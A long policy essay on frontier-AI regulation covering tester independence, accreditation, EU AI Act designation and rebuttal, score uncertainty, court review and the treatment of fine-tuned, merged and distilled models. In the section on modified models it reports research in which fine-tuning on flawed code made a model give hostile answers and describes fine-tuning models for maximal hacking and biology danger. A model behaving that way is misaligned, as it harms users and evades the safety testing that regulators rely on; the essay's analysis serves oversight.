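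Even with a common test, developers shouldn't choose the tester. Suppose the legal cutoff is 50%, a model's true score is 52%, and results from different independent verification organizations (IVOs) vary around the true score with a standard deviation of 2 points. A randomly chosen IVO has about a 16% chance of reporting a score below the cutoff. If the developer can try five IVOs and submit the lowest result, the chance rises to 1 − 0.84^5, or about 58%. An official should therefore assign the IVO and make the final decision, using the IVO's report as evidence.

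### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require outside evaluations but no licences. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that developers could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, as in the FRONTIER Act.

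The report would carry much less weight, however. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block the model, and the court would defer to neither the department nor the evaluator. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

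Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative text and did not include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply at length. Cimino promised to revise the section that overrides state laws and to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. He also said that the standard of proof for blocking a model should not be so high that the government never uses the power.

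That would answer part of the criticism, since a state could then require evaluators to be competent, which the federal text does not. But developers would still choose their evaluators. Mowshowitz objects that an evaluator picked by the company would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. A court that owes the evaluator no deference offers some protection when a report wrongly finds a model dangerous, but a report that wrongly finds a model safe never reaches the court.

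### What accreditation asks of other laboratories

Laboratories that test drinking water or electrical goods commonly prove their competence under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, inspects the laboratory and approves it for particular tests. The laboratory must show that its staff are competent and impartial, that each method suits its purpose, and that it knows how uncertain its results are. Repeating a test under the same conditions should give nearly the same result.

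The standard also requires laboratories to compare their results with those of others where possible. In a typical comparison, an organiser sends the same sample to each one and scores the results:

z = (laboratory's result − accepted value) ÷ standard deviation allowed

By the usual convention, a z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a laboratory with a z of 3 or more in either direction must find out what went wrong. Suppose several AI testers measure the same model, the accepted score is 52%, and the scheme allows a standard deviation of 3 points. A tester that reports 43% has a z of −3 and would have to investigate.

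AI testing has little of what this requires. There is no agreed method for testing most dangerous abilities, so two testers can get very different results without either making an error. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, differed widely because the testers used different setups. Testers also lack a stable sample, since developers update and withdraw models. An open-weight model solves that problem. The American, British and Singaporean institutes used one, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for a joint exercise in 2024, but it covered subjects such as academic knowledge, not weapons or hacking.

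Access alone can't make up for this. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Congress could start with the Commerce Department's laboratory accreditation programme, which already approves testers of voting machines and encryption products. Accreditation for short general-capability tests looks feasible soon, provided the approval covers a type of test, so that it doesn't lapse whenever the questions change. Methods for testing whether a model can help with biological weapons need to be established before testers can be accredited to use them.

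### How much testing existing bodies can do

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best-resourced government tester. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, and by that December it had tested more than 30 models. CAISI has had far less. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. King notes that the earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. The version introduced in July omits this, and a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no section that funds the new Under Secretary's office.

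The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many were lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the office supervises much more than advanced models. It planned to buy technical help with safety testing under contracts worth about €9 million. Private evaluators have often worked to tight deadlines. METR had access to OpenAI's o3 for about three weeks before its release in April 2025, and to GPT-5 for about four. Anthropic has since widened the range of evaluators, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

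Suppose a capability trigger required one thorough test of each model a year, and each test took six people four weeks. If testers worked 45 weeks a year, the 30 models that Epoch AI expects above 10^26 operations by 2027 would need roughly 16 full-time testers. More than 200 models, its figure for 2030, would need at least 107, about as many as the British institute's whole technical staff in 2025. A Massachusetts proposal described in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* calls for independent evaluations every four months, which would triple the work. Cheap general tests could screen out most models first, but skilled testers would still be scarce because AI companies want to hire the same people.

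The case for private testers is partly that they could grow faster than a government agency. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, argues for licensing them instead of just funding CAISI because "the tests don't exist yet". That is a reason to pay many groups to invent tests, but it is a problem for a licensing system, because the Under Secretary can't honestly find an applicant's methods adequate if adequate methods don't exist. The FRONTIER Act also gives developers a year to hire an IVO after the first one with spare capacity gets its licence. With 180 days allowed for writing the licensing rules, developers might not have to hire one until 18 months after enactment, and they would never have to if no applicant qualified.

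### Lenient testers and competition

King argues that competition would improve testing because IVOs would build track records, and no developer would want a verifier known to be slow or incompetent. The idea comes from a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them.

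Developers pay the testers, so testers compete to offer what developers want. Developers want speed, low prices and competent staff, but they have much less reason to pay for a tester who is unusually good at finding dangerous abilities. King relies on the threat of license revocation to supply that reason. The threat is weak for errors that stay hidden, and a model that wrongly escapes regulation may cause no visible harm for years.

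Rules on conflicts of interest only partly help. The FRONTIER Act bars the auditors of large developers from having a financial interest in their clients or taking fees that depend on the result. For IVOs, it leaves the details of these rules to the Under Secretary. Anthropic would exclude evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially. But very few companies would be big enough to need an IVO, and an IVO with two equal clients would lose half its income if one left. The risk that a developer will hire someone else next year could therefore influence an IVO's results even if its fees don't depend on them.

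A better arrangement would have developers pay into a common fund, from which an official assigns and pays the testers. Pollution control provides good evidence for this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that combined random assignment, central payment and repeat checks. Auditors under this system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The FRONTIER Act already allows for repeat checks, since the Under Secretary can order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings. Testers could still compete, with more work going to those whose results are confirmed.

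When testers rotate, each new team must learn the company's systems, and more outsiders see its secrets. These are serious drawbacks for a deep assessment like METR's, but they matter much less for a short standard test of whether a model exceeds a legal threshold.

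## How a developer can contest a designation

Even a competent, independent tester can get a score wrong, so a developer needs a way to dispute a decision that depends on it. The EU AI Act has a detailed procedure for such disputes, and EU courts have ruled on a very similar procedure for large online platforms.

### Rebutting the compute presumption

A developer notifying the European Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP may attach "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to argue this.

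The more promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. For example, a company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a training run that went badly could show that its model scores far below the leading models. Besides benchmark results, the Commission wants information on the model's design, size, training data and expected use of tools. It also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so poor scores should help a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP more than one trained with 10^26.

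A developer can also agree that its model has the capabilities but argue that it doesn't pose the risk. The Commission won't accept safeguards as grounds for this argument, because a model with safeguards still poses risks that its developer has to keep managing. The guidelines give no example of an argument of this kind that would succeed.

Before rejecting a developer's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, let it reply and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the developer's duties end only on the day the Commission notifies it of the decision.

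### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can also designate a model as part of the regulated class even if it falls below the compute threshold. It may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then demand documents or evaluate the model.

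To designate a model, the Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- benchmark results, including the model's adaptability, autonomy and access to tools
- the model's reach among businesses
- the number of registered end users

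The Annex assigns no weights to its criteria. Its only figure concerns reach: a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Suppose a distilled model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP matches the leaders on most benchmarks and has 12,000 such users. If the developer proves that one benchmark score was too high, the Commission can still rely on the other criteria, because Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls for an overall assessment. An error in one score is therefore less likely to overturn a designation than it would be if the decision were based on a formula with a cutoff.

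Starting six months after a designation, the developer may ask the Commission to reassess it. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, and the Commission may decline to reassess. The release of much better models could be such a reason, since the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

This procedure works badly when a developer discovers a mistake in the test late. Suppose the Commission designates a model in January, and in May the developer discovers that the scoring software had counted wrong answers as right. The time limit for going to court, normally two months and ten days, has passed. The developer can't request reassessment until July, and the Commission could then object that the error predates the designation. The Act should let a developer reopen a designation whenever it can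 show that the test was faulty.

Article 52 also limits reassessment to models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII. If a model is above the compute threshold and its developer's rebuttal fails, the developer has no equivalent right, even if newer models later far surpass that model.

Article 52 requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain how to file notifications and reassessment requests, but they don't name any designated model or successful rebuttal. Unofficial websites that report designations in 2026 are poor evidence unless they cite a Commission decision.

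### What there is to argue about in a score

If the Commission adopted the scoring formula from Hobbhahn and colleagues, with its threshold of 0.99, a developer just above the threshold could object to the test setup, to leaked questions or to mistakes in the answer key. GPQA-diamond, the science test, has 198 questions, so five wrong answers in the key could change a model's result by 2.5 percentage points. With the formula's weight of 3.27, that would change the final score by 0.08.

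Even a flawless test has sampling error, because 198 questions are a small sample of all the questions that could measure the same ability. For a model that answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error is:

Standard error = √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

On a 198-question test, a score of 50% has a standard error of √(0.25 ÷ 198), or about 3.6 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about twice that far, or 7 points, either way. The formula multiplies this score by 3.27, so a 7-point change moves the total by about 0.23. Including the other three tests widens the interval around the total only to about 0.25 either way, mainly because two of them have far more questions.

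A regulator could reply that the law names this test, so the developer isn't entitled to different questions. In that case only the variation between runs matters. Hobbhahn and colleagues would average three runs of GPQA-diamond, which reduces that variation but can't correct for an unlucky choice of questions. If the choice of questions and the variation between runs each account for half of the original variance, the interval after three runs is about 5.7 points either way for general ability on such questions, but only about 2.8 points for performance on these 198 questions.

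Which interval applies depends on what the law regulates. The EU AI Act regulates capabilities, and a test is only evidence of them, so the wider interval seems right. The narrower one would be right if a statute defined the regulated class by the score itself.

### Guard bands

Testing laboratories have the same problem when a measurement falls close to a limit, such as the permitted amount of lead in water. ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory standard, requires them to specify a decision rule for how they account for uncertainty when they declare a pass or fail. The simplest rule compares the measured value with the limit. Other rules move the cutoff by a safety margin called a guard band, which is often as wide as the 95% uncertainty.

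With a line at 0.99 and a guard band of 0.25, a law could set the cutoff at 0.99, raise it to 1.24 or lower it to 0.74. Four models from Hobbhahn and colleagues' data would fare as follows:

| Model | Score | No guard band (0.99) | Doubt favours the developer (1.24) | Doubt favours coverage (0.74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.79 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
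| Mistral Large | 0.94 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The rule about doubt therefore determines the outcome of the two close cases. If a model's true score is 0.99, the chance that the law covers it is 50% without a guard band, about 2.5% with the higher cutoff and about 97.5% with the lower one. Reducing one kind of mistake makes the other more common. With the higher cutoff, a model whose true score is 1.24 has a 50% chance of not being covered, even though it is clearly above the line.

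The regulator can narrow the guard band by retesting borderline models on new questions. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many questions, or about 800 for GPQA-diamond. Writing them would be expensive, but only close cases would need them. The direction of the guard band could also depend on the duty, so that doubt counts against the developer for light duties and in its favour for costly ones.

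### How strong a rebuttal must be

The AI Act puts the burden of proof on the developer if a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Below that threshold, the Commission has to justify a designation. The best guide to how much evidence a developer needs is the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which puts special duties on "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms. A company that exceeds the DMA's numerical thresholds may try to rebut the presumption that it is a gatekeeper, under a provision worded very much like Article 52 of the AI Act.

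In September 2023, the Commission designated ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022, far above the 45 million threshold. According to *Digital Markets Act* (2024), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, ByteDance argued that its market value came mainly from China, that many TikTok users also used rival services, and that competitors had successfully copied TikTok's main features. The General Court, which hears such cases first, rejected all these arguments.

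The EU General Court's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024) holds that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that its evidence calls the presumption into question. Raising doubts is not enough, but the company doesn't have to disprove the presumption conclusively. Its evidence doesn't have to be numerical, as long as it relates directly to the presumption. An AI developer could therefore submit both benchmark scores and an expert's account of what its model can't do.

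The Court gave no percentage for "high". If sampling is the only source of error and there is no other evidence about the model, a score of 0.94 implies roughly a 65% chance that the true score is below 0.99, which looks like mere doubt. A score of 0.80 implies about a 93% chance, which might be high enough.

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, describes Advocate General Biondi's October 2026 opinion, which advises the Court but doesn't bind it. Biondi would keep the standard and dismiss the appeal. Biondi also thinks a company must submit all its rebuttal evidence with its notification. That rule would be harsh under the AI Act, because a developer who notifies the Commission before training has only forecasts to submit.

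A developer could argue that the AI Act's standard is lower than the DMA's. The General Court relied on two words in the DMA, "exceptionally" and "manifestly", and Article 52 of the AI Act contains only "exceptionally". The Commission's guidelines add "manifestly", but the Commission acknowledges that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

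The AI Act also lacks the DMA's second stage, in which the Commission can investigate a plausible rebuttal in depth. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* reports that all the companies that reached this stage kept the investigated services, including Microsoft's Bing and Edge and Apple's iMessage, free of gatekeeper duties. The Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its browser without an investigation. A strong rebuttal can succeed, but a developer may have only one chance to make it under the AI Act.

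### What EU judges can review

EU judges check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and sufficient, but they usually leave complex technical judgments to the Commission. A mistake is grounds for overturning a designation only if it affected the outcome. In the ByteDance case, the General Court found that the Commission was wrong to dismiss the company's low EU revenue as irrelevant, but upheld the designation for other reasons. Similarly, an error of 0.08 from five wrong answer keys could overturn the designation of a model that scored 1.05, but not one that scored 1.66.

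A developer may do better to challenge the procedure than the measurement. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), TikTok disputed how the Commission had counted users to calculate a supervisory fee. The EU General Court annulled the fee decision because the Commission should have set out its counting method in a delegated act, not in the decision itself. If the Commission introduced a benchmark formula only through guidelines, a developer could make the same objection, since the AI Act also calls for a delegated act.

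A developer's rivals may also go to court. The browser company Opera challenged the Commission's decision to exempt Microsoft Edge, which had passed the user threshold (Stanciuc, 2026, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*). The General Court upheld the exemption in September 2026. Developers with burdensome duties could have a similar motive for challenging a competitor's successful rebuttal.

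Litigation is slow compared with AI progress. ByteDance's case took eight months even under an expedited procedure, and the Court refused to suspend the designation in the meantime. The best score on the Epoch index rises by about nine points in that time, at a rate of 14 points a year. Other cases take much longer. Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) reports that the General Court annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace in June 2026, a year after the Commission had withdrawn it.

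### American courts and emergency orders

American judges also tend to defer to agencies on scientific facts. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a finding that is arbitrary or lacks substantial evidence, meaning evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate. *Loper Bright* changed who interprets ambiguous statutes but not this deference on facts. An agency that found a model above a 0.99 threshold based on a score of 1.05 would probably win if it had explained how it dealt with the uncertainty, but it could lose if it had ignored the developer's evidence of a 0.25 margin of error. Courts normally consider only the evidence the agency had when it decided, so a developer should submit its own test results before then.

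Courts limit their deference to agencies even in national security cases. In 2021, the Defense Department listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. A federal judge in Washington blocked the listing because the department lacked substantial evidence. It had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on an award its founder had received from the Chinese government.

The FRONTIER Act would send disputes over its emergency orders to the same court, after an expedited hearing within the government. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, the Secretary of Commerce would have the burden of justifying the order. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, but would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require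 a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

The summary doesn't specify a standard of proof, but the definition of catastrophic risk makes the Secretary's task easier. That definition covers any "foreseeable, material risk" of harm on the required scale, so the Secretary would have to prove that such a risk exists, not that the harm is likely. A 5% chance that a model will help someone kill 50 people might well count as material. A developer would then gain little by showing that the harm is unlikely, and would have to challenge the evidence for the 5% estimate.

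Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, so one violation a day throughout a 45-day provisional order could cost up to $450 million. Few developers would take that risk while waiting for a hearing. The time limits offer some protection, because a final order expires after 90 days and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. In the EU, a designation stays in force until the developer persuades the Commission or a court to end it.

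## Fine-tuned, merged and distilled models

A designation applies to one model, but developers and their customers keep changing models after testing. A law based on capability must therefore specify when a changed model counts as a new one and who has to test it.

### Four ways to change a model

Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as the original training, but much less can change how a model behaves. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

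Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. The arithmetic takes very little compute, but finding the best way to combine the weights means testing many candidates. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2025) merged a Japanese-language model with two models trained for mathematics, mostly in English. On a test of mathematics in Japanese, the three original models scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%, while the merged model scored 52.0% without further training of the weights.

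Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google model. Before the training, the Alibaba model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition. Afterwards it solved 15, and 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer. Thirty problems are a small sample, but the model's score on the science test GPQA-diamond also rose, from 49.0% to 59.6%.

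Fine-tuning Qwen took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. That is at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, excluding generating the examples, and would cost about $20 at $3 per chip-hour. Qwen's original training used roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 140,000 times as much.

Qwen probably had much of this ability already, and the training brought it out. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites studies that found fine-tuning mostly enhances what a model can already do. If that is generally true, the original developer could find many of these abilities by trying some cheap fine-tuning before release.

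Added tools and software can raise a model's score without further training, as Strands Agents' software did on ARC-AGI-3. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a provider that adds planning and external tools to a chat system, which lets it act much more independently. Under EU rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, a changed system is compared with the version its provider first assessed. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no such baseline assessment.

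### The one-third rule

Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is presumed to be one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission. The modifier's documentation need only cover the modification.

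An earlier draft proposed a fixed threshold of around 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The final threshold is a third of the original model's training compute. For Qwen2.5-32B, that is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, some 400 times higher than the draft figure. The European Commission explains that training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. It also acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the final threshold.

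The rule gives odd results when the original model's training compute is secret. A modifier who can't know or estimate it must instead apply a limit of one third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a modifier who knew this would have a limit of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, six times as high.

Another weakness is that a series of small modifications may never cross the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't specify whether one company's successive modifications are added together, and advises companies to keep a running total. The gap is wider when several companies modify a model in turn. If three companies each add 30% to the compute of the version they received, total compute grows by a factor of about 2.2 (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3), but no company exceeds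 the one-third threshold.

The guidelines count the compute behind merged weights towards the new model's total, so merging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP gives 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. Models that people merge often descend from the same original, as the three in Akiba and colleagues' experiment did, and simple addition would then count the same training several times. For distillation, by contrast, the guidelines count the compute used to generate training examples that aren't public, but not the compute used to train the model that produced them. A student model can therefore benefit from a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP while almost none of that compute counts towards the student's total.

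### The American rules, and one model that escapes them all

The final version of California's SB 1047 would have covered a model made by fine-tuning an already covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reproduces the definition, which does not mention merging or distillation.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* describes a loophole in which a developer trains a model to just below the threshold and then improves it in a separate run that is also below. The FRONTIER Act would close this loophole by adding later training to the original run. But the U.S. House of Representatives text counts later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and it is unclear how this applies when someone other than the original developer does the later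 training. Suppose a start-up spends $1,000 fine-tuning an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. If the original training counts, the start-up has made a frontier model and must publish a transparency report or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. If only its own training counts, it could change the model a great deal and have no obligations under the Act.

New York dropped the distillation clause from the RAISE Act in March 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the clause covered models made by using a larger frontier model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Mondaq reports that it applied only if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the distillation.

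None of the four rules would cover the model in this hypothetical case. A company takes an open-weight model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tunes it on the outputs of a stronger model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Generating the outputs and fine-tuning the model takes 5 × 10^23 FLOP in total, which costs $350,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. The resulting model is nearly as good at hacking as the stronger one.

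| Rule | When a modified model counts | Why the example escapes |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | The modification takes more than a third of the original compute | It took 1/120 |
| Final SB 1047 | Fine-tuning a covered model takes at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | The original was not covered, and both figures are too low |
| FRONTIER Act | Original and later training together exceed 10^26 operations | The total is 6.05 × 10^25 |
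| Original RAISE Act | Distillation from a frontier model costs at least $5 million | It cost $350,000 |

The Commission still has some room to act, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the test is whether the change is significant. But the Commission says in its own FAQ that companies become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically" when they pass a third, and a small company could reasonably rely on that.

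### Comparing behaviour before and after

A legislature could instead measure how much the model has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes two ways to do this.

Their preferred method compares capability profiles. Testers use the ADeLe scales to give each model a level in four broad domains, then add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a rise or a fall:

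Distance = |change in domain 1| + |change in domain 2| + |change in domain 3| + |change in domain 4|

Suppose the original model's levels are 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 2.5, and the modified model's are 3.2, 3.4, 4.6 and 2.5. The distance between them is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 0, or 0.9. If the legal threshold were 0.8, the modified model would count as a new model. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose a sum because successive changes in the same direction add up exactly. If three companies modified a model in turn, a regulator could see how much each contributed.

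The other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose the original model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly and the modified one 70%. If their answers were unrelated, both would be right on 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on 0.4 × 0.3 ÷ 3 = 4%, so the expected agreement is 46%. If they actually agree on 82%, CAPA is (0.82 − 0.46) ÷ (1 − 0.46), or about 0.67. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, which predicts later behaviour better but requires access to those probabilities.

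The two measures can give different results. A model can keep the same profile while getting different questions right, or it can give identical answers to easy questions and improve sharply on hard ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth, but they accept that a profile will miss a model that has improved at only a few tasks.

That makes sense for deciding whether a model is new, but not for a safety trigger. Fine-tuning on virology could barely change the results in any of the four broad domains. Comparing answers to virology questions would show the change, but it would also flag a model that had become worse at virology. A safety law should therefore count only improvements, and treat a large difference as a reason to test for the danger itself. Neither measure is designed to detect a change in a model's conduct, such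 as the one Betley and colleagues found. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies but leave that to later work.

Both methods require testing every modified model, so the report also considers cheaper proxies: the money, compute or data that went into the change, the variety of the data, and how strongly the change altered the model. No single proxy suits every case. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits, uses no training data and usually makes a model slightly worse. Some fine-tuning methods adjust only a small set of added weights and need much less compute than full fine-tuning, so the same compute can produce different amounts of change. Removing knowledge is also much easier than adding it.

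Pacchiardi and colleagues propose experiments on the most common methods of modifying a model. For quantisation, a regulator could store models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and measure how much each model's profile changes. If the number of bits reliably predicts the change, the regulator could set a limit on it. Pacchiardi and colleagues did not run this experiment. They also set no threshold for any of their measures, and regard setting one as a policy choice. They treat tools and better prompts as changes to the surrounding system, not the model, so a tool that triples a model's score would not make it a new model.

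### Who should test

The guidelines don't specify who is responsible for a modification below the one-third threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. The AI Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the provider what they changed. Orrick recommends contracts that require reports, allow audits and make the modifier pay for any fines it causes. A company can impose such terms on a business customer, but it can't enforce them against everyone who downloads its weights. New York's governor seems to have anticipated this problem. Under a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer that reports an incident involving a model modified by an unaffiliated party may describe the limits of its own knowledge.

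Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would have the original developer test the base model on standard benchmarks and the modifier test the changed model in its intended setting. If the developer keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can later check whether the developer or the modifier caused a failure. To decide which modifications are substantial, they would combine a compute threshold with a structured review of the risks that the change creates or increases. They would give small firms simpler duties but keep them liable for harm.

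This division suits a bank that adapts a model for its customers, but it works less well for hobbyists. Six benchmarks at Hobbhahn and colleagues' limit of $1,000 each would cost $6,000, about 300 times the $20 of computing used to fine-tune s1. Testing 10,000 modified models would cost $60 million, mostly for models that nobody uses. A criminal who fine-tunes a model to write malware won't report the results, so the burden would fall almost entirely on harmless people.

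The original developer is in a better position to test modifications that take little compute, because it can easily make them itself. Before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking, and found that it still did worse than the company's closed o3 model. A law could require such tests for every open-weight release near the capability threshold and set how much compute they must use, such as 1% of the original training compute. Modifiers who used less than that would then usually not need to run their own tests.

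Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model. Stronger teacher models and better training data also appear after release, when the developer can no longer recall the weights. The developer or a government institute should therefore repeat the worst-case test every year or so on models that remain popular. If the result is bad, they can at least warn the people who have to defend against the model.

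Closed models are simpler to deal with because customers fine-tune them on the developer's computers, so the developer can inspect the data, test the resulting model and withdraw it. The FRONTIER Act lists enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing weights and adding a feature as examples of a "substantial modification" if the change makes a new risk assessment necessary. The developer would then have to publish a new transparency report.

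That leaves well-funded companies that deliberately make someone else's open model more dangerous, like the one in the example that escaped all four rules. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers triggers based on compute, on the amount of fine-tuning data and on control of the weights. A compute trigger misses changes that need little compute, and a company can stop just below the threshold. Control of the weights is easy to establish, but a trigger based on it would cover every hobbyist. A narrower rule would require a company to test any model it has trained for, or advertises as good at, one of the dangerous abilities named in the law. The maker of a customer-service chatbot would have nothing to test, and a company selling a hacking model would find it hard to claim it didn't know what the model could do.

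## What outsiders can check: compute compared with capability

A rule based on capability would cover a hacking model that a company made from someone else's open model, but the authorities could enforce it only if they knew the model existed. Enforcement depends on what outsiders can find out without trusting the developer, and they can find out much more about compute than about capability.

### The traces a training run leaves

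A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them and a lot of electricity. Sales and company records show who owns the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Epoch AI located the buildings for only about 15% of the chips, but it limited its search to large sites.

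Cooling equipment makes a data centre recognisable in satellite images. A program that searches such images found every data centre in its test sample that used more than 10 megawatts, but missed all four smaller ones. The table below shows what sites of different sizes look like from outside and how long each would take to reach the legal thresholds. It gives computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips and assumes they run at half their top speed in an 8-bit number format.

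| H100 chips | Power | What shows from outside | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A huge building and power supply | 1 day | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers, unusual for a building of its size | 12 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 4 months | 3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 3 years | 32 years |

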